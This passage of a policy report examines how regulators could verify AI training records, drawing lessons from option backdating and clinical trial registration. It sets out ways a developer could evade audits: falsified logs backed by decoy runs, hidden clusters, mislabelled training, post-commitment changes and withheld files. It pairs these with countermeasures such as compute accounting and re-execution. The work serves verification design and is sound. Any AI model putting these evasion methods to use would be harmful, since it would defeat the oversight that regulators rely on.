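For example, if the later return is lower for 38.5% of grants, the estimated share with manipulated dates is 23%. A test of the assumption about honest grants replaced the stated dates with random ones. The later return was then higher 48% of the time, which is close to half and suggests that the method slightly underestimates manipulation.

They focused on unscheduled grants with an exercise price equal to the market price, where executives had the opportunity and the motive to backdate.

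| Grants | Number | Estimated share manipulated |
|---|---|---|
| Before the two-day rule | 13,828 | 23.0% |
| After the rule, all | 6,494 | 10.0% |
| After the rule, reported on time | 5,002 | 7.0% |
| After the rule, reported late | 1,492 | 19.9% |

The manipulation rate among grants reported late was almost as high as the rate before the rule. These grants made up 23% of all grants after the rule but an estimated 46% of the manipulated ones.

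The two-day deadline also left some room for backdating by executives who met it. An executive who reported on the second day could have moved the grant date back by at most two days, so for these grants Heron and Lie also compared just the two days before the grant date with the two days after it. They estimated that 11.8% of these grants had manipulated dates, compared with 0.3% of all grants reported within one day.

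### Late reports and forward-dating

Nearly a quarter of executives missed the new deadline, and about 10% reported more than a month late. University of Michigan's *Executives continue to play dating games with stock options* attributes these figures to a study by Narayanan and Seyhun of more than 638,000 grants from August 2002 to the end of 2004. They calculated that an executive with options on a million shares could gain about $1.2 million by reporting 30 days late.

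The SEC rarely punished late filing. In *Stock Options*, a report for the US Congress, Bickley and Shorter (2008) count six late filers the SEC had acted against since August 2002, usually as part of a larger investigation. But the advisory firm Glass Lewis found about 6,000 late reports of grants with questionable timing between January 2004 and June 2006.

Even so, the share of grants reported on time rose from 66% in late 2002 to 87% in 2005, according to Heron and Lie. The SEC made electronic filing compulsory in June 2003, which may have helped by making timely reporting easier.

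Some executives found a way to manipulate the grant date and still report on time, which *The Dating Game* (Narayanan and Seyhun, 2008) calls forward-dating. Suppose the board grants options on 15 April at $40 and the share price is falling. The executive waits until it reaches $35 on 25 April, gives that as the grant date and reports it the same day. The report looks prompt because the two-day limit runs from a date the executive chose. The paper found signs of this among reports filed on time. After a fall in the share price, executives were more likely to use the full two days, and the price tended to rise after the reported grant date.

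### What the estimates cannot separate

Executives can also profit from an accurate grant date. A board might grant options just before it announces good news, or after a fall in the share price that it expects to be temporary. Either practice could produce the same price pattern, but the pattern should appear however quickly the executive reports the grant. The pattern was absent when executives reported within a day, which suggests that these practices had little effect on the estimates.

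Public anger over the collapse of Enron and WorldCom may also have made executives more careful, which could explain part of the fall from 23.0% to 10.0% but not the difference between prompt and late reports afterwards. The end of the internet boom may have contributed too, because backdating is most profitable when share prices swing widely. Before the rule, Heron and Lie estimated that 29.0% of grants at companies with volatile shares had manipulated dates, compared with 13.6% at companies with stable ones. The fall remained after they controlled for volatility, company size and the year, but it was no longer statistically significant in a smaller sample of companies whose auditors they could identify.

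Backdating itself partly creates the link between delay and manipulation. Suppose a board grants options on 20 June, and the executive reports them that day but gives the grant date as 1 June. The executive will appear to have taken 19 days to report. The 19.9% figure therefore does not show that lateness causes backdating, although lateness is still a useful warning sign.

Honest executives may be quicker to report, so the 0.3% estimate does not prove that a one-day deadline would reduce manipulation to that level for everyone. Erik Lie has nevertheless argued for reporting on the day of the grant, since the form is short and some executives already file it that quickly.

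### Clinical trial registration

The option rule limited the time in which executives could use hindsight. Clinical trial registration also limits hindsight, but by requiring researchers to publish their plan in advance. A trial may measure deaths, heart attacks, blood pressure and many other outcomes. If a useless drug has a 5% chance of appearing to help on each of ten independent outcomes, the chance that it appears to help on at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Researchers who choose their main outcome after seeing the results can pick that one and report that the drug worked.

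A public registry records a clinical trial's primary (main) outcome with a date. The American registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000. In 2005, an international committee of medical journal editors began requiring researchers to register a trial before enrolling the first patient if they wanted to publish in its journals. Many researchers did not comply. *Registration of published randomized trials*, which combined 19 studies, estimated that the share of published trials with any registration rose only from 25% in 2005 to 52% in 2015.

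*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by one American government institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, none of which had been registered before publication, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Of the 25 published from 2000 onwards, all of which had been registered, only two (8%) did. Twelve of those 25 found a benefit on some other heart-related measure, so researchers could have claimed success in many more trials if they had been free to choose the outcome after seeing the results.

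Kaplan and Irvin do not claim that registration caused the change. Ordinary heart care had improved, which made it harder for a new treatment to show an added benefit, and the institute had become more closely involved in running its trials. The timing also complicates the comparison, because 18 of the 25 registered trials in their list started before the registry opened in 2000. For those trials, registration could have fixed the choice of outcome measure before publication but not before the trial began.

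### Plans that nobody checks

Other studies suggest that researchers often ignore a registered plan if nobody enforces it. *Is Mandatory Prospective Trial Registration Working to Prevent Publication of Unregistered Trials* (Scott, Rucklidge and Mulder, 2015) examined 181 trials in five psychiatry journals that required registration in advance.

| What happened | Trials |
|---|---|
| No registration found | 21 |
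| Registered after the trial began | 61 |
| Primary outcome unclear, or registry not open to the public | 39 |
| Registered in time, but published a different primary outcome or time of measurement | 17 |
| Article matched the registry, but the researchers had changed the entry after the trial began | 17 |
| Registered in time, with no change found | 26 |

Only 14% of the trials met the journals' requirements. The journals still published all 61 trials that were registered late, including 30 registered at least a year after they began.

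These results are not unusual. *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023) combined earlier comparisons and estimated that 29–37% of studies had a mismatch in at least one primary outcome. Researchers may have had good reasons for some of the mismatches, and many of the earlier comparisons did not record whether the researchers disclosed the change. But in the psychiatry trials, seven of the twelve mismatches that Scott and colleagues could classify made the results look more favourable.

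Requiring registration may still help somewhat. *Empirical evidence for outcome reporting bias in randomized clinical trials of acupuncture* found a mismatch in 34% of articles in journals that required registration, compared with 58% in other journals. But the study compared only 71 articles, and more careful researchers may have chosen the stricter journals.

Giving the plan to someone who could check it has not reliably helped either. The 2023 review describes an experiment in which medical journals sent peer reviewers registration information for the study they were reviewing, but this did not reduce mismatches. An auditor of training records would probably need a specific duty to compare the developer's plan with what happened, as well as access to both.

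A dated plan makes it possible to count departures from it later. Scott and colleagues could detect the 17 altered entries because some registries keep old versions. Dated commitments to a training plan and its amendments would make alterations detectable in the same way.

### Lessons for training logs

The option studies suggest that grace periods would be risky for training logs. Suppose the rule in the 60-day example requires a root for each day but gives the developer two extra days to send it. On the evening of day 36, the developer could still rewrite its logs for days 34, 35 and 36. It could erase 30,000 of the 60,000 reinforcement-learning steps from the logs, leaving the 30,000 that the rule allows. If each root were due by midnight on the day it covers, the developer could erase at most 10,000 steps.

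Forward-dating shows why the developer should not control when the deadline starts. If a root were due only when the developer declared a stage of training complete, the developer could delay the declaration while it rewrote the logs. A fixed daily deadline prevents this and lets the recipient tell that a root is late without trusting any date the developer supplies. The SEC usually could not do this with option grants, because it did not know when a board had made its decision.

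Lateness should also have a consequence that doesn't depend on a regulator having time to investigate. The auditor could, for example, re-execute all training covered by a late root at the developer's expense, which would cost about $770,000 per day of training at the prices assumed earlier. This would give the developer a strong reason to be on time and focus the audit on the records it had extra time to change. A developer that sent the root to a second recipient on time should not have to pay.

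However, the fall from 23.0% to 10.0% cannot be used to forecast results for AI training. Heron and Lie could estimate how many dates were false because stock exchanges had published prices that executives could not alter. No such independent record exists for a model's loss or rewards. Their method also needed thousands of grants and could not prove that any particular one was false. A regulator would have far fewer large training runs to study and would have to judge each one.

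Public prices also explain why prompt reporting worked so well for options. An executive who reports a grant on the day it is made cannot claim last month's price, and does not yet know whether today's price will turn out to be a low. Training loss has no public record to check against, so a developer's same-day report can still contain a false loss curve.

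## What commitments leave undetected

An auditor needs evidence from other sources to find out whether committed records are true and whether they cover everything the developer trained. This evidence can include re-executed training, chip counts and accounts from people who worked on the run.

### Records that were false from the start

An intact chain of hashes can still contain invented entries. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (Xu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a ledger in which a trainer records each batch, the test results and a hash of the weights, then links the entries. An auditor recomputes the hash of the dataset list, replays the chain, compares the first and last weights with the expected ones and looks for inconsistencies. Xu and colleagues state that these checks establish the integrity of the record but do not show that the training took place as described. A trainer could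 pass them after inventing everything between the first and last weights.

In the 60-day example, the developer could commit to a false account on each of the six days of reinforcement learning, claiming that it was doing supervised training. It would need each day's account ready by midnight. To pass re-execution, the accounts would have to include checkpoints from a decoy run, which would cost about $4.6 million over the six days.

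The daily deadline also means that more people have to know about the deception. A developer that rewrites its logs a year later can give the job to one or two trusted employees. To falsify them every night, it needs people to run the decoy and assemble the false record while other engineers work on the real run. Suppose each person who knows has an independent 2% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one of them does is about 4% with two people and 45% with 30. A developer with enough money and loyal staff could still succeed.

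Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective for checking many kinds of claim. An auditor could pick a few days at random and ask the engineers who were on duty whether the committed logs match what they remember.

Scher and Thiergart also suggest checking the chips' behaviour. An inspector reads the code for some approved work while measuring the chips' power use and network traffic, and later takes only the measurements. In the example, the inspector could take a baseline during the first week. The switch on day 31 would probably change the pattern, because the chips would spend part of their time generating answers, which tends to use less power than processing text in bulk. A developer could try to imitate the baseline by running its training less efficiently. Scher and Thiergart think a 20% slowdown might be enough to get past simpler versions of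 this check.

Cankaya points out that an auditor can recheck old records with newer software, so a forger also has to guess at tests that don't exist yet. The auditor can do this only if the developer still has the files.

### Undeclared runs and hardware

The developer could instead keep an honest record of one run and break the rule in another. Suppose it completes the declared 60 days of supervised training, but copies the checkpoint from day 30 to a second cluster and carries out the 60,000 reinforcement-learning steps there. The copy has had 300,000 supervised steps and 60,000 reinforcement-learning steps, so reinforcement learning makes up 16.7% of its training steps. All the commitments are genuine, and the declared run would pass any number of re-execution checks, but this establishes only how the developer trained the declared model and provides no information about the copy.

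*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) explains why this gap is hard to close. A government can prove that it has an AI capability by demonstrating it, but cannot easily prove that it lacks one. Even if it describes one team's work in detail, it may be unable to show that no other team exists. Inspectors therefore check what a party has declared and search separately for omissions. They can also use the fact that computing power is finite, since the more of it a developer can account for, the less it has left for anything hidden.

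Scher and Thiergart call this approach compute accounting. Suppose the developer owns 20,000 chips and uses 16,000 of them for the declared run. That run takes 38.4 chip-hours per step, so the other 4,000 chips could complete 2,500 steps a day at the same efficiency, or 60,000 in 24 days. To rule out a hidden run of that size, the developer would have to account for more than 92% of its total chip time over the 60 days.

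The accounts are also imprecise. Chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so a run that needs 10²⁵ operations may use 1.5 × 10²⁵. An auditor that counted only the necessary operations would find a third of the work unexplained. The hidden training in the example could fit within that third, since it would need only a tenth as much computing power as the declared run. Timing a re-executed stretch on the same type of chip would help the auditor estimate more accurately how much chip time the declared work should take.

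All of this depends on a reliable count of the developer's chips. Shavit proposes a directory that follows each chip from the factory to its owner. The last recorded holder would be responsible for any that went missing. In 2023, fewer than two dozen factories in the world could make chips advanced enough for efficient training, which makes the directory more practical. It would be less complete for chips already sold. Harack and colleagues add that a country could make chips in secret, although the money and skilled workers it devoted to known factories would limit how many.

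Electricity use provides another check. A group of 4,000 NVIDIA H100 chips would draw roughly 5 megawatts, based on Scher and Thiergart's figure of about 130 megawatts for 100,000. In a declared data centre, an inspector could compare its power use with what the declared chips should need, though a mixture of old and new chips makes this harder. A separate 5-megawatt site would be difficult to find. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate of about 500 data centres worldwide with a capacity above 10 megawatts, and there are many more below that size. They recommend tracking chips instead of relying on finding secret data centres.

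If the developer says some of its chips are idle, an auditor can test this by filling their memory with random data and quickly asking for samples back. A chip that still holds all the data has no room for a model. Cankaya estimates that filling the working memory of a group of connected servers would take tens of minutes.

Network taps do not remove the need for these checks. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) describes how to hash all the traffic of a monitored cluster, but explicitly excludes undeclared hardware. Harack and colleagues conclude that if a perfect system covers 80% of another country's computing hardware, how much a government should worry depends on the political reasons for the agreement. In the example, the uncovered 20% is the 4,000 chips, which are enough to break the rule.

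### True records with misleading labels

A developer can also record everything that happened but label it misleadingly. In the 60-day example, it might commit to every prompt, answer, reward and checkpoint from days 31 to 36, but write "supervised" in the field for the training method. Re-execution would succeed because the computation took place as recorded. An auditor that only counted the labels would miss the reinforcement learning.

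The commitment still fixes the contents, so the auditor can examine the batches and code instead of relying on the label. Cankaya treats a developer's labels for its network traffic the same way. The labels help the verifier choose what to open, but the auditing environment checks them against the data.

People can honestly disagree about some labels. Suppose a model writes many answers, a program scores them, and the developer trains on the best ones with the same loss it uses for ordinary text. Engineers could reasonably call this either supervised training or reinforcement learning, so the rule has to define reinforcement learning in terms of things the record contains. For instance, it could count any step that trains on the model's own answers as reinforcement learning if a score determined which answers to use or how much weight to give them.

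A step count can also understate the share of computing power used for reinforcement learning. If reinforcement-learning steps take three times as long as supervised ones, a developer that used its full allowance of 30,000 steps would comply with the 5% limit while spending 13.6% of its chip time on reinforcement learning. A regulator that cared about computing power would need to set the limit in chip-hours instead of steps.

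Xu and colleagues compute the dataset commitment in their ledger from a list of document identifiers. Unless each identifier is calculated from the document's text, for example by hashing it, the commitment fixes only the identifiers, and someone could change the text without detection.

### Changes after the last commitment

The developer in the example could commit its logs honestly for 60 days, send its last root, and then run 60,000 steps of reinforcement learning from day 61 to day 66. The resulting model would have 660,000 steps of training, 9.1% of them reinforcement learning. The commitments would correctly describe the day-60 model, but not the one the developer released.

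Comparing the hash of the released weights with the last commitment can show that the weights changed, but not why. According to Scher and Thiergart, developers often change a model between outside testing and release. Developers may also store the weights at lower precision to make the model cheaper to run, which changes the file completely without any further training. A rule should therefore require a commitment for every change up to release, including the code for any conversion, so that an auditor can repeat the conversion and compare the result.

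If customers can use a model only through the internet, outsiders have no weights to hash. Confidential computing, which uses protected areas of chips, could report the hash of the model in use. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), published by the research organisation FAR.AI, lists several limits of this method. Users have to trust the company that designed the chip and the way it manages the encryption keys. Current versions offer little protection against skilled physical attacks and are impractical for the most powerful models, whose weights take up several terabytes of memory.

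Scher and Thiergart suggest a simpler check, in which evaluators repeat their tests on the public service and compare the results. This could catch the substitution of a very different model, but six days of extra training might not change the scores on those tests. Harack and colleagues suggest that browsers could eventually check certificates for AI services as they now do for websites, though they think the necessary changes probably aren't feasible in the short run.

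A developer might also keep the altered model for its own staff. Checks at release would never apply to it, so one of Cankaya's sample treaty rules requires approval before internal use as well.

### Lost and withheld records

A commitment is of little help when the developer cannot or will not produce the file an auditor asks for. Nobody can reconstruct a checkpoint from its hash. An unopened commitment does not prove that a record existed, since the developer could have sent 32 random bytes.

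A rule can be stricter about some files than others. Any developer can keep several copies of the metrics and their salts in different places, so it has little excuse for losing them. The checkpoints are far larger, so a regulator might reasonably tolerate the loss of a few of the 600.

The pattern of missing checkpoints can also suggest deliberate deletion. If six checkpoints disappeared independently and at random, the chance that all six came from days 31 to 36 would be less than one in a million. But a developer may store a week's checkpoints on the same equipment, so one failure could destroy them all. Such a pattern would therefore justify an investigation, but it wouldn't prove that the developer deleted the checkpoints deliberately.

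Under Cankaya's system, a developer that cannot produce a file fails the challenge. Shavit similarly argues that refusing to cooperate would itself indicate guilt, as in a financial audit. Without such a rule, a developer would have an incentive to lose an incriminating file. The penalty for losing a file should be at least as large as the penalty for the violation it might have revealed.

An auditor can detect some losses early by checking that the developer still has its checkpoints. If each checkpoint has a Merkle tree of 8,192-byte blocks, the auditor could open one random block from each every month. Including the proofs, this comes to about 5.5 megabytes a month for all 600 checkpoints. An entirely missing checkpoint would fail its first check, but one missing 1% of its blocks would have a 99% chance of passing each time. The auditor could do the checks at the developer's site so no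 weights leave it.

### A recipient that colludes or never looks

A recipient that helps the developer cheat can replace the hash for day 31 and change its own list to match. Witnesses or a second recipient can expose this, but only if they are independent. In Cankaya's worst case, a government and all its domestic companies act together, so a domestic regulator's list would give a foreign government no assurance. For data centres under a treaty, Harack and colleagues suggest having the developer, the verifier and an outside party each supply a device to compute the same commitments. The devices could alert everyone if their results differed.

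An auditor's equipment can also be compromised. A tampered computer with access to the expected weights could return them without doing any training. Cankaya's solution gives the large computer only the inputs and keeps the developer's claimed result on a much simpler device, which compares it with the large computer's output.

An honest recipient may not look at the records, just as no one looked at Fina's certificates in the public logs for 18 months. Harack and colleagues distinguish the time of an activity from the times of the commitment, the check and any enforcement. In the example, the developer exceeds the limit on day 34 and commits to its records that night. If the auditor opens them a year later, the model may already have been in use for ten months.

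Regulators can test whether a recipient is paying attention. For instance, a regulator could ask a developer to hold back one root without warning the recipient, then see how long the recipient takes to report it missing.

### Telling a fault from cheating

When a check fails, the auditor has to decide whether the developer cheated or something broke, which Cankaya calls the attribution problem. The checks lose much of their deterrent effect if developers can blame every mismatch on a malfunction, but the agreement soon collapses if the auditor treats every malfunction as a violation. Cankaya cites the mistaken intelligence about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction as a warning against acting on ambiguous technical evidence.

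| What the auditor finds | Possible innocent cause | Reasonable first response |
|---|---|---|
| No root arrived by the deadline | Network or recipient failure | Ask the second recipient |
| A file is missing | Storage failure | Record a failed challenge; look for copies |
| A file does not match its hash | Flipped bit, or a program saved it in a new format | Record a failed challenge; find the differing blocks |
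| Re-execution gives different weights | Hardware noise, arithmetic error or wrong software version | Repeat the stretch and check its neighbours |
| The auditor's own computers disagree | Fault or tampering in the audit equipment | Withhold the verdict and examine the equipment |

A bit flip is an accidental change of a single 0 to 1 or 1 to 0, sometimes caused by a cosmic ray. If the developer has kept the hashes of all the blocks in a checkpoint's Merkle tree, the auditor can compare them with hashes of the file's blocks to find the damage. A single bad block suggests a storage fault, because substituting another checkpoint would change nearly every block.

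The auditor can then prove that the mismatch came from a bit flip by repairing the block. An 8,192-byte block contains 65,536 bits. The auditor changes one bit at a time and hashes each version. Trying all of them takes about a second on an ordinary processor core. If one version matches the committed hash, it must be the original block, because nobody can feasibly find a different block with the same hash. The block hashes take up about 22 gigabytes per checkpoint, or 0.4% of the checkpoint's size.

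This repair works only for damage that occurred after the commitment. It doesn't help when hardware noise or arithmetic errors during training make an honest stretch fail re-execution. If each honest stretch has a 0.5% chance of failing, 29 checks would produce at least one failure in 13.5% of honest runs. A regulator that acted only after two failures would act against 0.9% of honest runs, but its chance of catching the developer in the example would fall from 95% to 80%.

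Checking the neighbouring stretches would work better. Of the 60 false stretches in the example, 58 have another false one on each side. If a stretch fails, the auditor can rerun the ones before and after it for about $154,000. The probability of two independent faults there would be one in 40,000. A defective machine could still spoil several stretches in a row, so the auditor should also rerun the failed stretches on other hardware and check the maintenance records.

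Cankaya recommends testing the system beforehand to learn what usually causes false alarms. The two sides should also agree on a series of steps, each requiring more disclosure, that ends with a finding of either technical error or deliberate cheating. Cankaya does not specify the steps, partly because choosing them is a political question. The steps should include a limit on faults in the verifier's equipment, because a dishonest verifier could deliberately cause failures to leak secret information one bit at a time.

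Harack and colleagues suggest that, as a possible last step, human assessors could examine the secret files in a closed facility and report only whether the developer had complied. Because the assessors would remember what they saw, they might have to accept restrictions afterwards, such as a ban on working for leading AI companies for several years.

### Deterrence and false confidence

Supporters of partial verification argue that it does not have to catch every violation. Shavit and Cankaya both assume a "covert adversary", which breaks a rule only if it expects to still look compliant. Such a developer has no incentive to cheat if the chance of detection, multiplied by the loss from being caught, is greater than the gain. Because the developer has to avoid detection every time, several imperfect checks may be enough. Four independent checks that each have a 30% chance of detecting a violation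 would together have a 76% chance.

The checks may not be independent, because training on an undeclared cluster would escape the hash comparisons, loss tests and re-execution. Cankaya also notes that an attacker can practise in secret on a copy of the verification system and use only the methods that work reliably. Later detection may not deter a developer that expects a decisive advantage from a forbidden model.

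Partial checks can also make a regulator too confident. Suppose that ten of 100 developers break a rule, five by falsifying the records of a declared run and five by using undeclared hardware. The audit catches 95% of the false records but none of the undeclared runs, and every honest developer passes.

| Group | Developers | Expected to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 90 | 90 |
| False records of a declared run | 5 | 0.25 |
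| Undeclared hardware | 5 | 5 |

About 5.5% of the developers that pass have broken the rule. A regulator that thought the audit caught 95% of all violations would estimate 0.55%, a tenth of the true figure. If the audit led the other five violators to switch to undeclared hardware, all ten would pass and the regulator would have gained nothing. Some would probably comply instead, because hiding thousands of chips is much harder than editing a log.

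The rule itself can also create false confidence, because a developer could stay well below the 5% limit and still train a dangerous model. Cankaya argues that overall measures, such as total training computation, provide little evidence of whether a developer follows more specific rules on how it builds and uses AI.

Harack and colleagues observe that no agreement in history has been perfectly verifiable. The 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union on intermediate-range missiles came fairly close, after years of negotiation over one narrow class of weapon. The Biological Weapons Convention still lacks verification, partly because the great powers thought secret violations were unlikely to threaten them seriously. How much assurance is enough therefore depends on how much harm an undetected violation could do. If the 5% rule is meant to slow the whole industry down, a good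 chance of catching large violations may be enough, but it would not be if one hidden run could cause a catastrophe.

A regulator can reduce the risk of false confidence by publishing the scope of each audit along with the result. In the example, it could report that it had re-executed 29 of the 600 stretches and had not inspected the developer's other 4,000 chips.
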